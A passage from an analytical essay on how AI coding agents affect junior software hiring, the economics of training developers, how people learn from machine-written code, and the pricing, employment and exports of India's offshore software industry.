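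Advertisements for junior jobs fell by 14 to 15 percent relative to senior ones. The decline was larger than in other computing occupations, and advertisements for mechanical engineers showed no such change. The average experience requirement also rose, from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 a year later, almost entirely because employers wanted more experience for jobs with the same title.

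The timing is puzzling, as it is in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study. The drop appeared soon after November 2022, when ChatGPT could write short pieces of code but could not work on a company's software by itself. Firms' expectations about AI may have played a part. The end of the hiring boom may have too, if firms that can choose among many applicants become pickier about beginners.

To see how the content of junior jobs changed, Westby and colleagues took all the advertisements that mentioned a skill and calculated what share of them were for juniors. They then compared the share in November 2023 with a prediction based on the year before ChatGPT:

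| Skill | Junior share, November 2023 | Predicted junior share |
|---|---|---|
| Problem solving | 16.7% | 13.1% |
| Attention to detail | 25.2% | 23.2% |
| Artificial intelligence | 14.3% | 27.8% |
| Business process | 14.9% | 28.6% |
| Operations | 14.1% | 31.0% |

Westby and colleagues stress the rise in mentions of problem solving in junior advertisements, and the even larger rise in mentions of interpersonal communication. They conclude that firms reorganised junior jobs around skills that complement AI. The evidence for this is weak. The predictions extend one year's trend in a straight line. For communication that line reached zero, so any junior advertisement that mentioned it looked like an increase. Employers can also put "problem solving" in any advertisement.

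The figure for business process is more relevant, because people who write specifications have to understand how a business works. By late 2023, juniors' share of the advertisements asking for that knowledge was about half the share expected from the trend. Employers apparently looked to experienced people for it. Westby and colleagues list only the five skills with the largest rises and the five with the largest falls, and neither requirements writing nor software architecture is among them. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about the demand for specifiers.

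AI skills did not save junior jobs either. Between October 2022 and October 2024, the number of junior advertisements asking for them fell from 1,915 to 1,029, and the number of senior ones from 4,338 to 3,934. These are falls of 46 and 9 percent. (Westby and colleagues give 86.1 and 10.3 percent because they divided by the later numbers.)

Hosseini and Lichtinger examined the tasks listed in job advertisements across all occupations. After 2023, firms that adopted AI increasingly left tasks that AI can do out of their junior advertisements, but not out of their senior ones. The study found no measurable movement of typically senior tasks into junior advertisements, which would be expected if AI were turning juniors into designers.

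### After coding agents arrived

Raymond and Dillon's records end in June 2025, just before Anthropic and Cursor began to sell versions of their coding tools for large companies. In the payroll data of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which run a year longer, the gap for young workers in exposed occupations rose from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. It grew by a little under half a point a month between ChatGPT's release and July 2025, and by slightly more than a third of a point a month after that, during the first year in which firms used agents widely. These figures are weak evidence about software, because they combine many occupations in which agents were still rare, and because firms may take a year or more to change their hiring plans.

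The change appears sharper in South Korea. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) reports that the country's major technology companies have largely stopped open recruitment of junior software engineers and now hire experienced people as needed. According to its interviews with 14 engineers, senior engineers working with AI now do work that once went to beginners. So few interviews can't show how common this change is, but it is the same division of labour that Raymond and Dillon suspected was behind their numbers.

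Agents could extend the effect to experienced developers. With a coding assistant, somebody still had to divide up the work, put the pieces together and fix what broke, and firms kept hiring experienced people who could do this. Agents now do much of this work. Raymond and Dillon's method could show whether hiring of experienced developers also falls, since large firms often buy new AI tools through existing contracts with fixed review dates.

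## How developers learn to specify when junior coding jobs shrink

The experienced developers whom firms still hire mostly learned their trade in junior jobs, which firms now fill less often. A developer who once spent a night fixing double refunds will specify what the system should do when the payment company doesn't answer. Junior developers gained such experience while doing useful work. If every firm hires only people who learned elsewhere, there will eventually be fewer of them to hire. No single firm has much reason to prevent this, because its competitors would get part of the benefit. The worry is misplaced if firms find another way to pay for training, or if people can learn to design software without years of coding.

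### Why a firm trains people who can leave

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms have little reason to pay to teach skills that other employers can use, because a rival can hire the worker as soon as she has them. *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by Garicano in Silicon Continent, explains that professional firms got round this by giving juniors routine work that customers paid for. A law firm could bill a first-year associate's contract reviews at $400 to $600 an hour, which covered her salary while she learned. In the same way, a junior developer who builds an online shop's refund page from a list of scenarios delivers something useful while she is still learning.

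Garicano and Rayo (2013) modelled this bargain in *Relational Knowledge Transfers*. In their model, the novice has no money to pay the expert for teaching, and she can't credibly promise to pay later because she can leave once she knows everything. Kellogg Insight, published by Rayo's business school, gives the example of a cook who learns all he can from a master chef and then opens his own restaurant. The expert therefore teaches in instalments. She gives the novice some knowledge for free and takes what the novice then produces, and the prospect of further lessons keeps the novice from leaving.

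Suppose both sides discount the future at a rate r a year, training lasts T years and a fully trained person produces F a year. To keep the novice from leaving, her output has to grow at the rate r until it reaches F, so it must start at F × e^(−rT), where e is about 2.72. Because output grows exactly as fast as the future loses value, each year of it is worth the same in today's money, and the whole apprenticeship is worth

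T × F × e^(−rT)

to the expert. A longer apprenticeship brings more years of work but starts with a less productive novice. The value is highest when T = 1/r, and the novice then starts at F/e, or about 37 percent of full output. Garicano and Rayo (2017) call this the "1/e rule".

In an invented example, a trained developer produces 100,000 a year, and the firm and its junior both discount the future at 25 percent a year, compounded continuously. The firm first gives the junior enough free teaching to produce 37,000 a year. Her output rises to 47,000 after one year, 61,000 after two and 78,000 after three, and she is fully trained after four. The arrangement is worth 147,000 to the firm. In the model she earns nothing until she is fully trained, but real firms pay juniors something, though less than they produce.

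### When a machine does the routine work

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models training when a machine can do simple work. Nobody will pay a junior for work the machine can do, so the firm must teach her for free until she is better than the machine. But AI may also make a fully trained person more productive, which gives the firm more to teach and more to earn. The net effect on the firm's profit from training depends on the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a novice who can only just beat the machine. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable for the firm as it was before AI.

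The threshold follows from the 1/e rule. The firm never charged for the first 37 percent, so a machine that is weaker than this takes away nothing that the junior was paying with. A stronger machine forces the firm to start her at the machine's level, a, and the apprenticeship shrinks to ln(F/a)/r years, each worth a to the firm. With the same 25 percent rate:

| Output of a junior who just beats the machine | Output of a trained developer | Ratio | Length of training | Value to the firm |
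|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 100,000 | – | 4 years | 147,000 |
| 30,000 | 100,000 | 3.3 | 4 years | 147,000 |
| 60,000 | 100,000 | 1.7 | 2 years | 123,000 |
| 90,000 | 100,000 | 1.1 | 5 months | 38,000 |
| 90,000 | 150,000 | 1.7 | 2 years | 184,000 |
| 90,000 | 300,000 | 3.3 | 4 years | 441,000 |

The model also assumes that teaching costs the expert nothing. If teaching one junior takes 50,000 worth of an experienced developer's time, the firm loses money in the fourth row but still gains in the others. The fifth row shows that training can continue when the ratio is below e, but it is no longer guaranteed.

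Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) suggests that a company compare what a highly trained person produces with AI against what the AI produces alone. Nobody seems to have measured this ratio for software. If an agent alone can do half of what a trained developer did before AI, the developer has to produce at least 36 percent more with its help to stay above the threshold. If it can do 90 percent, she has to produce about 2.4 times as much. Anthropic's engineers estimated in 2025 that Claude made them 50 percent more productive, which would be enough in the first case but not in the second.

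For software, the model's least realistic assumption is that people can learn as fast as somebody teaches them. In the model, apprenticeships last for years only because the expert holds back lessons to keep the novice working, so a shorter one is good for the novice. A developer can't learn architecture as fast as it can be taught, because many bad decisions only show when somebody has to change the system years later. If learning takes four years and the firm profits from the junior for only five months, somebody else has to pay for the rest of the training.

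Juniors may learn from routine work as well as offering it to employers in return for training. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes junior tasks such as writing boilerplate code as individually worth little but collectively teaching the judgement that senior jobs require. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) likewise assumes that workers acquire skill through the tasks they perform. If that is right, automating routine work removes both what juniors learn from it and what they can offer in return for training.

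*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models how automating entry-level work could affect a whole economy. In the model, novices learn by working alongside experts, and firms automate more entry-level work than is good for society because they ignore the skills that later generations will lack. If AI automates 30 percent of entry-level tasks, long-run growth falls by about 0.35 percentage points a year. This slower growth would erase a one-time productivity gain of 7 percent within 20 years and leave output 14 percent below its path without AI by 2100. If AI automates only 5 percent of these tasks, growth falls by about 0.05 points a year.

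Ide calls these back-of-the-envelope calculations. He assumes that about two thirds of growth comes from passing on skills, and he leaves out anything AI contributes to new ideas. He also concedes that automating a task that teaches nothing does no harm. Some junior coding work was tedious and taught little, though it is hard to know in advance which tasks those are.

### Offshoring moved the first job abroad

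Offshoring also took routine programming away from junior people in rich countries. American enrolment in computer science degrees fell steeply in the early 2000s and took years to recover. But the dot-com crash also gave students good reason to stay away, and it came just as companies were sending more work to India. Tambe and Hitt's studies don't settle how offshoring affected junior workers, because they sorted workers by occupation, not seniority. They found a higher risk for older IT workers, which isn't what one would expect if offshoring had mainly removed entry-level jobs, but their survey couldn't count graduates who never got a job.

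Later complaints about a shortage of experienced developers would prove little either, because American employers already couldn't find enough programmers in the late 1990s, before most firms had sent any work abroad.

Even if offshoring did little lasting damage to the supply of experienced people, that would be weak reassurance about AI, because offshoring moved junior jobs to another country. Clients such as FINANCE in effect helped train beginners there, and Western firms could later employ the experienced ones in India or bring them over on visas. When an AI agent does the routine work, beginners in both countries lose that practice.

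### Understanding code that a machine wrote

People who let an agent write their code can still learn from reading it, but several experiments suggest they learn less. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computing students built a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. Half used a coding agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards the students answered 12 questions about their own programs, such as what a piece of code was for and what would happen if it changed. They then had 20 minutes to add features, and both groups could use only the chatbot.

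The agent users built the game faster and more accurately than the chatbot users, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. They were slightly better at adding features, but only because they started with better code. After accounting for that, they did worse. With the agent, students with little prior knowledge submitted programs as good as those of stronger students, but understood them less. So the skills people had acquired earlier, mostly without agents, still helped them.

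The students who approved the agent's changes file by file understood more than those who accepted them automatically, but they also knew more to begin with. Their understanding was still below the chatbot users' average.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested a skill closer to verification. Their 35 participants, a mix of students, academic staff and professional developers, each wrote one short Java program alone and another with an AI chatbot, and read the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in both programs and in a finished version of the third, and asked the participants, who had not known about this task beforehand, to find them.

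| Program | Planted errors found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

The loss looks small compared with the time saved, since writing a program took about 15 minutes with AI and 25 without it. But each program was a single short function, and some participants expected the difference to grow with the size of the task. The AI was also a fairly small model that often needed correcting, so participants probably engaged with the code more than they would with a current agent. Five participants said their own programming mistakes showed them where to look for errors. This is direct but modest evidence that people learn to check code by making mistakes themselves. Screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how much participants tested the AI's code and their own.

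Beginners show a similar gap. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave 55 first-year students three exercises in the C language, with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89 percent, against 69 percent for the search group, but remembered less about the exercises afterwards (41 against 53 percent). Two days later the recall scores were 39 and 52 percent. Because the gap barely changed, the ChatGPT users seem to have learned less at the start rather than forgotten faster.

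The evidence is mixed. An earlier experiment that Bergh and Vassar cite found that AI helped beginners write better code with no significant loss of knowledge a week later. Oertel and colleagues mention two studies that found little or no difference in how well people understood existing code, but those had only 15 and 21 participants, too few to detect a moderate difference. In a larger experiment they describe, 52 developers learned an unfamiliar software library, and those who used AI scored lower on a quiz, especially if they had delegated the coding.

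There is therefore fairly good evidence that people understand a program less well when a machine has written it. Experiments that last a few hours can't show whether they also become worse at specifying and designing. A developer who directs ten agents may not need to remember which functions a program contains, but she does need to notice when it does the wrong thing.

Interviews with 13 Brazilian interns and junior developers suggest that AI both helps and hinders learning to specify (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026, *Verification-Conditioned Use*). Most used AI for tasks whose results they could check and avoided it for architecture and business rules. But one, on a financial project, let AI implement a business rule he had not mastered. The client noticed an error, and the team had to undo the change.

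In 12 of the 13 accounts, juniors had stopped asking senior colleagues which syntax or library to use, because AI answered that, and instead asked about the company's rules and about design. Future specifiers need these conversations, and juniors may now have them earlier in their careers. But most of the 13 thought they were learning more superficially. Bastos and Ribeiro call this a "formative paradox", because employers increasingly want the ability to judge code, which people used to acquire by writing it. The interviewees were not always good judges of themselves, since nearly all said that AI makes developers dependent and nearly all denied that this applied to them. All 13 had jobs, so the study leaves out people who never got one.

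### Teaching design directly

One reason for optimism is that junior work was never a well-organised education. Novices met problems in whatever order they came up and got help when a senior had time. With an agent, a junior could build a refund rule into a website, build it again as a separate component, and then see which version is easier to adapt to a hypothetical change in the law on returns. Before agents, she might not have learned this until the law actually changed.

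There is evidence that AI can teach people at work. The Slow Panic's *The Apprenticeship Cliff* describes a study in which customer-support staff with two months' experience and an AI tool did about as well as staff with more than six months' experience and no tool. Those who had used the tool kept part of their improvement when it was down, so they had learned something from it. However, customer support is very different from software design.

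How the tool behaves seems to make a large difference. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 54 people studied programming problems with one of three kinds of help:

- an ordinary AI assistant
- an AI teacher that refused to give complete solutions
- the same kind of teacher with a workbench for writing, running and debugging code.

The learners worked through one problem, tried a second with help only if they needed it, and solved a third alone. Those with the workbench improved most, whether they started with little knowledge or a lot. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the trial tested short algorithm problems, not design. Still, The Slow Panic cites a similar result, in which students whose AI tutor had safeguards against giving away answers avoided the 17 percent loss in performance that a general assistant caused.

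Firms want finished work, so they buy agents that give the answers these tutors withhold. A junior could ask an agent to withhold the answer, but three of the 13 Brazilians said their deadlines already assumed AI use. Teaching tools are therefore more likely to help at university, or in time an employer sets aside for learning, than during a project.

Schools may also be able to teach only part of design outside a real system, if Naur was right that people learn to judge a program by working with it. Exercises with known answers can show a student how to divide a program into parts, but they don't prepare her for a shop manager who forgets to mention how the warehouse works.

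### What firms and universities have tried

Most remedies so far are proposals or single examples, and few people have measured their results. One senior engineer interviewed for *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* described starting juniors on simple, clear tasks, then giving them larger ones that require them to define the problem themselves and consult the right senior colleagues. This amounts to training in specification. The paper also recommends judging junior candidates by whether they notice gaps in their own knowledge and errors in what AI gives them.

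According to IMD, a business school, some firms keep junior jobs even though this looks inefficient. They treat the cost as an investment in experience. They also learn from the juniors, who use AI tools more than anyone else in the firm and see where the output is wrong.

*How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* suggests building the first job around supervising and correcting AI. In its call-centre example, a voice agent would become an escalation specialist, then a quality evaluator, then a designer of AI conversations, and finally an operations supervisor. A software firm could similarly start juniors on code review, which would again give them work the firm needs. But Balepur and colleagues' students understood less when they reviewed code than when they wrote it, so such a job may need some hours of programming by hand to teach as much as the old junior job did.

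Other industries already fund this kind of practice. US rules require nuclear plant operators to train regularly on simulators, because normal automated operation rarely exercises the skills they would need in an emergency. A software firm could give its junior developers an afternoon to find a planted fault in an old system without using AI agents.

Someone still has to pay for the training. Kellogg Insight mentions contracts under which trainees accept lower pay for a long period after training, which would discourage them from leaving only if the firm could enforce the contracts. Singapore refunds firms up to 90 percent of wage costs when they provide certified training, according to Silicon Continent. Competing firms could also share the cost of a joint programme. None of these approaches is specific to software.

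Universities could also take over more of the training. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* proposes compulsory courses whose goals students can't reach by letting AI do the assignment, and Bergh and Vassar want assessments that require students to explain and recall what they submit. Rayo wants universities to teach broad principles, so that from their first day on the job graduates can do things that AI cannot do alone.

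This would spare a firm the cost of bringing a graduate up to the machine's level, but it would not change how much the firm could earn by training her further. In the invented example, with the machine at 90,000 and a trained developer at 100,000, that gain would still be five months of paid work. The machine's level also keeps rising. Garicano insists that any remedy must keep working as AI improves, and a student who starts a four-year degree now will graduate into a job market with agents her teachers have never used.

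## What AI is doing to the offshore software industry

Indian software suppliers have long hired tens of thousands of graduates a year, trained them on simple tasks and made much of their profit from the graduates' work. Coding agents can now do many of those tasks for far less money. The industry's recent results are therefore an early test of whether AI will take over the programming that companies in rich countries sent abroad, or will instead make distant teams easier to work with and bring them more business.

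### How a supplier makes money from beginners

Suppliers traditionally organise their staff as a pyramid, with a few architects and project managers at the top and many young programmers at the bottom. 虎嗅网's *AI做多印度，做空印度软件外包* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, explains that graduates start with testing, maintenance and basic coding and work their way up. Suppliers bill clients for staff time, so they grow by winning more projects, hiring more engineers and billing more hours.

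In the invented example, an Indian supplier charged 200 a day for each person. Suppose it works in teams of ten, with an architect who costs it 400 a day, two experienced developers who cost 200 each, and seven juniors who cost 100 each. The team brings in 2,000 a day and costs 1,500, so the supplier keeps 500. It makes 700 a day on the juniors, breaks even on the experienced developers, and loses 200 on the architect. Real suppliers charge more for architects than for beginners, so the pattern is less extreme in practice.

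Dhruvaraj (2026), in *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle*, gives the example of three engineers who use AI to do work that used to take five. At that rate, the project takes 78 days instead of 130. If AI replaces only junior work, the architect still spends 13 days and the experienced developers 26, but the juniors' time falls from 91 days to 39. Suppose also that the AI tools cost the supplier 1,000.

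| Arrangement | Client pays | Supplier's costs | Supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, 130 days at 200 | 26,000 | 19,500 | 6,500 |
| With AI, 78 days at 200 | 15,600 | 15,300 | 300 |
| With AI, old price for the finished result | 26,000 | 15,300 | 10,700 |
| With AI, the saving split equally | 23,900 | 15,300 | 8,600 |
| With AI, old price minus 25% | 19,500 | 15,300 | 4,200 |
| With AI, old price minus 30% | 18,200 | 15,300 | 2,900 |

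If the client pays by the day, the supplier loses 40 percent of its revenue and almost all of its profit, because the days AI eliminates are the profitable ones. If the client pays the old price for the finished result, the supplier's profit rises by 65 percent. AI has cut the supplier's costs by 4,200, which is 16 percent of the old price, so the supplier gains only if the price falls by less than that.

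These figures hold only if the supplier stops paying for junior time it no longer needs. If the juniors sit idle, their 52 days cost another 5,200, and the supplier earns less than before AI even at the old price. To keep them all busy, it would need 2.3 times as many projects.

### Clients ask for lower prices and measurable results

Clients are asking for price cuts larger than the supplier's savings from AI in this example. *AI reshapes India’s IT services sector contracts* (Ishwarbharath B, Abhirami G and Suresh, Reuters, 2026) quotes the chief executive of Persistent Systems, a mid-sized Indian supplier, as saying that clients wanted the same work faster and for 25 to 30 percent less. Dhruvaraj reports demands in the same range from clients who reopen contracts before they expire. Others want more work for the same money. One industry executive told her, "AI moves in months; contracts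 move in years." The research firm Gartner says such renegotiations are becoming more common but are not yet widespread. Most involve large companies that can measure how much AI has raised productivity.

Some contracts already tie payment to results. At Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest Indian supplier, about 80 percent of contracts do so in the division that handles clients' finance, human resources and similar work. A person familiar with the matter told Ishwarbharath B and colleagues that the share had doubled since late 2023. According to people who know the deals, Cognizant agreed to split savings from AI with Daimler Truck, and HCLTech will receive nothing from the German energy company E.ON in the first year of a cloud-management contract. Later payments from E.ON depend on efficiency gains and other results.

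The TCS and E.ON examples don't involve writing new software, and paying for results is easier when the results can be counted, such as invoices processed or money saved on computing. For a new billing system, the client and the supplier would first have to agree on a specification of the result. FINANCE's project managers found many gaps in the specification a supplier wrote for CORPORATEPAY. Paying for results therefore doesn't free the client from specifying, and it gives both sides a stronger reason to argue about what the specification meant.

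A fixed price also leaves the supplier with the risk that AI improves more slowly than expected. Mohit Joshi, chief executive of Tech Mahindra, told analysts that some rivals were assuming productivity gains of 70 to 80 percent over five to seven years and guaranteeing prices on that basis. If that means 70 to 80 percent less labour, the 130-day project would shrink to 26 to 39 days, but the architect and the experienced developers already spend 39 days on it. Such a promise pays off only if AI also takes over much of the design and supervision, which agents do less reliably than coding. Infosys says it has walked away from contracts that no longer made economic sense.

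The largest suppliers are growing more slowly than some mid-sized ones. In April to June 2026, revenue grew by 1 to 3 percent at TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech, by 16 percent at Persistent and by a third at Coforge. A huge workforce is less help in winning contracts than it used to be. According to the research firm HFS, smaller suppliers win work by sending senior people quickly and pricing flexibly. TCS says new work has so far made up for falling prices. A supplier that cuts its prices by 25 percent needs a third more work to bring in the same revenue.

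Profits have held up relatively well. IANS's *India’s IT services sector growth to remain muted in 2 fiscals* (2026) reports that the rating agency Crisil expects operating margins of 22 to 23 percent this financial year. Part of the reason is a weaker rupee, which Crisil puts 5 to 7 percent lower. Most clients pay in dollars and most staff earn rupees, so the fall widens the wage gap. Crisil expects this benefit to fade next year.

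### Who is losing jobs and who is getting them

TCS is so far the only Indian supplier to have announced mass layoffs since AI tools became common. Ishwarbharath B and colleagues put last year's cuts at more than 12,000 people, while Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) puts them at nearly 20,000. The leading suppliers together added only 17 people, net of departures, in the nine months to December 2025, according to a figure from the Dutch bank ING cited by 虎嗅网.

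Hiring has since picked up a little. The five largest suppliers added 16,055 people between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025. The 2025 figure was unusually low because of the TCS layoffs, and the 2026 additions equal about 1.5 percent of the five firms' combined workforce of more than a million. From July to September 2026, TCS added 4,258 people, Infosys 4,480 and Tech Mahindra 1,928. HCLTech also grew, but Wipro shrank. The research firm UnearthInsight expects the five to add fewer than 30,000 to 40,000 people over the full year, the lowest number in a decade.

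UnearthInsight estimates that graduates make up 60 to 65 percent of the increase. Infosys hired 8,000 in the half-year and aims for 20,000 over the full year, and TCS expects to hire 25,000. Wipro had hired only 1,000 from colleges but planned to reach at least last year's 7,500. These numbers don't fit the view of V. Balakrishnan, Infosys's former finance chief, who told Reuters, "The pyramid model is gone." But The Economist's *India's IT sector is surviving artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that getting a first job has become harder.

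Mid-level employees seem to be at greatest risk. Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing company TeamLease Digital, says that layoffs exceed replacement hiring particularly among people with five to twelve years of experience in software maintenance, manual testing and technical support. In the United States, by contrast, firms using AI cut junior hiring and mostly kept their experienced developers. One explanation is that the experienced developers in Raymond and Dillon's study often design systems and take responsibility for them, whereas someone with ten years in manual testing may have done little of either. A graduate can learn to use the new tools and costs much less to employ. AI would then threaten routine work at any age, though one recruiter's account is weak evidence for this.

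### Exports are growing outside the big suppliers

India's exports of software services rose by 8.2 percent to $221.4 billion in the financial year that ended in March 2026, in the annual survey by the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank. If AI were already driving software work out of India, exports should have fallen. According to Business Standard's *India's software services exports rise 8.2% to $221.4 bn in FY26* (2026), the bank contacted 7,569 exporters, and the 2,363 that replied accounted for about 89 percent of estimated exports. The survey counts business process outsourcing, such as payroll, accounting and call centres, as a software service.

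The table shows these figures alongside the earlier ones in the Reserve Bank of India's *Survey on Computer Software and Information Technology Enabled Services Exports* (2025).

| Exports, $ billion | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | 2025/26 | Latest growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT services | 125.5 | 131.3 | 147.0 | 12% |
| Business process outsourcing | 50.1 | 55.8 | 56.0 | 0.4% |
| Engineering services | 9.6 | 10.8 | 12.0 | 11% |
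| Software products | 5.5 | 6.8 | 6.4 | −6% |
| Total | 190.7 | 204.7 | 221.4 | 8.2% |

IT services, which include most programming for clients, grew by less than 5 percent in 2024/25 and by 12 percent in 2025/26, although coding agents improved greatly during that time. Growth in business process outsourcing fell from 11 percent to almost zero. AI that answers customers and processes documents may be part of the reason, but one year of almost no growth isn't enough to establish that.

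The large suppliers got little of the growth. Business Standard's *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026) uses the balance of payments, another central-bank measure, in which software exports rose by $23.1 billion, or 12.8 percent, to $203.7 billion. Sales at the ten largest listed suppliers, which include Persistent and Coforge, rose by $3.2 billion, or 3.6 percent. Their sales equalled 71.9 percent of exports in 2017/18 and 45.8 percent in 2025/26. This ratio isn't a true market share, since the sales include some work by staff in other countries, but a fall this large still matters.

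Much of the missing growth probably went to captive centres. 虎嗅网 puts their number at about 2,117, with 2.36 million staff and revenue of about $100 billion. The Economist counts around six million Indians in IT, so captive centres may employ about two fifths of them, if the two figures cover the same kinds of jobs. The central bank's figures are consistent with this. Exports by private limited companies, the usual legal form for a foreign firm's Indian office, grew by 9.3 percent in 2025/26, according to IANS's *India's IT software exports rise 9.5 pc to cross $239 bn* (2026). Exports by public limited companies, which include the big Indian suppliers, grew by about 6 percent. The comparison is rough because many smaller Indian suppliers are also private limited companies.

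AI gives clients another reason to prefer a captive centre, because the parent company benefits at once if the centre's programmers finish sooner, with no hourly bill to renegotiate. But AI can't have started the shift to captive centres, because the large suppliers' sales had already fallen to about 65 percent of exports by 2020/21, before coding assistants were on sale. That share then fell faster as captive centres expanded after the pandemic, and AI may have added to the fall more recently.

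### Whether AI replaces distant teams or helps them

The case for AI replacing offshore developers is that clients sent abroad work they could specify and check from a distance, and such work also suits coding agents. Patrick Husting, a developer who had hired programmers abroad for 15 years, told LeadDev that he had stopped because of AI tools. An agent rebuilt the ride-tracking feature of his app for horse riders almost correctly at the first attempt, and he turned away a programmer who had worked with him for ten years. He also hopes to use AI to move the whole app to a new framework, but he would never have paid someone abroad to do that, so this use of AI would not replace offshore work.

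Reuters also heard from industry executives that they are losing some work entirely because clients use AI to do it themselves.

The case for the opposite effect is that working at a distance was expensive mainly because it took up the client's time, which AI can reduce. An Indian programmer who is new to a client's system can ask an agent, instead of the client's staff, to explain the old code. An agent can also turn a long meeting into a list of requirements and help a programmer phrase a question in clear English.

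However, the client can use the same tools at home. In the invented example, doing the job with a coding agent costs the client 33,000, including 40 days of its own people's time. A supplier that has cut its price by 25 percent charges 19,500, which is cheaper only if the client spends fewer than 17 days on the project. Before AI, offshoring saved money as long as the client spent fewer than 67.5 days. A supplier that only writes code has lost this customer, but one that takes over at least 24 of the 40 days of specifying, explaining and checking can still compete, and the difference in wages applies to that work too.

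The evidence on hiring is mixed. Lauren Thomas, an economist at the international hiring company Deel, told LeadDev that American and British firms had become slightly less likely to look abroad for software engineers and slightly more likely to look there for people who build AI. She said the total number of software jobs was still growing, but the share going abroad seemed to be flat or falling. Raymond and Dillon's estimate for India is too imprecise to settle the question. An ING study of September 2026 found little sign that AI was taking work from India, and put software exports at 5.2 percent of India's GDP, up from 3.3 percent before the pandemic, according to Business Standard's *India's outsourcing industry holds ground as AI reshapes jobs, says ING* (2026).

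Rising exports don't prove that AI has made it easier to work with distant teams, because nobody has measured whether clients now spend less time on their Indian teams. Companies may be ordering more software because it costs less, or filling captive centres that they planned before AI agents existed. The export figures also lag behind the technology, since they end in March 2026 and many contracts run for years. Growth in all Indian services exports slowed from 13.7 percent in August 2026 to 7.2 percent in September, according to webindia123's *India's services exports rise 7.2% to USD 39.3 billion in September* (2026), but one month doesn't establish a trend.

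As of late 2026, AI appears to be replacing routine tasks inside offshore contracts, while the work as a whole seems to have stayed in India and moved between employers. Hourly billing puts a job at more risk than being in Bangalore does.

Other exporting countries have a different mix of work. ING considers fears of disruption in the Philippines premature, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *研究显示：印度外包行业几乎没被AI挤占市场* (2026). But the Philippines relies more than India on call centres and office work, exports that have stopped growing in India. Teams in Eastern Europe have been selling specialised skills. Sam Clemens, co-founder of the software company Reprise, told LeadDev that he hired a team in Ukraine and Poland to build his product's AI infrastructure because it had built such systems before and his American engineers had not. His own team kept the parts that customers see.

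### Indian staff in design and client-facing work

NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, wants the country to stop being the world's back office and become its "AI-native architect". Suppliers have begun to act on the same idea. According to 虎嗅网, TCS plans a group of up to 8,900 engineers who work inside clients' organisations, learn how they operate and decide with them what AI should do, and Infosys plans about 6,000. This is close to finding out what the client wants, which Broadcom's engineers in Bangalore found hard to do from a distance. But 8,900 people would be less than 2 percent of TCS's staff.

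Many of the staff that suppliers are adding near their clients may not be Indian. Tougher American visa rules have led suppliers to hire more people locally as subcontractors. In the central bank's figures, exports of work that Indian staff did at clients' sites abroad fell from $19.0 billion to $18.4 billion in 2025/26, while the local sales of Indian companies' foreign subsidiaries rose by 29 percent, from $13.9 billion to $17.9 billion. Part of that increase probably comes from taking over other companies, but it is consistent with suppliers hiring more staff locally.

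In India, the skills employers want are changing faster than the skills of their staff. Sharma says hiring for AI, cloud, cybersecurity and specialised engineering is growing by around 16 percent a year, while overall IT hiring has fallen by 3 percent. She doubts that people who lose routine jobs have the skills for the new ones. Wipro has tried to retrain and reassign people after AI freed the equivalent of 20,000 employees' time, according to 虎嗅网. The broker Systematix expects suppliers to find work connecting AI to clients' systems, managing their data and running AI at scale, according to webindia123's *AI adoption to sustain demand for Indian IT services firms* (2026). That work requires technical skill and some knowledge of the client, but doesn't necessarily include deciding what to build.

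Indian firms are weaker in software products than in services. A firm that builds its own product has no client to write the specification, so it has to work out what customers want, which Indian suppliers rarely had to learn. India has about 20 percent of the world market for technology services but only 1 to 3 percent of the market for software that companies rent online, and its exports of software products fell last year. NITI Aayog wants the large suppliers to raise their research spending to 1 or 2 percent of revenue.

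Captive centres offer a more promising route. An engineer who spends years in a bank's Bangalore office learns the bank's rules and can ask colleagues about them, so she has much of the knowledge a specifier needs. 虎嗅网 reports that companies increasingly open such centres for AI, cybersecurity and product development rather than cheap office work. There are no figures on how many of the 2.36 million staff write specifications or choose designs. If many of them do, colleagues who earn much less will share the work that AI is supposed to leave to developers in London or New York.

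## How many people will be needed to specify software, and who they will be

Developers in New York and Bangalore can both make a living as specifiers if there is enough specifying to do. Discussions of AI and programming often merge two claims. The first is that the work left for people will be specifying, designing and checking software, and the second is that there will be enough of it for everyone who develops software today. If a firm keeps four of its ten developers as specifiers and dismisses the other six, the first claim holds, but the firm did not have enough of this work for all ten. Whether the six find similar work elsewhere depends mainly on how much more software people want when it gets cheaper.

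### How losing tasks can raise pay

Economists have asked the same question about offshoring. In *Trading Tasks* (2006; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2008), Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg modelled how pay in a rich country changes when sending tasks abroad becomes cheaper. In their model, making any product takes many small tasks, some easier to move than others. A firm moves a task abroad if the lower foreign wage saves more than the distance adds in costs.

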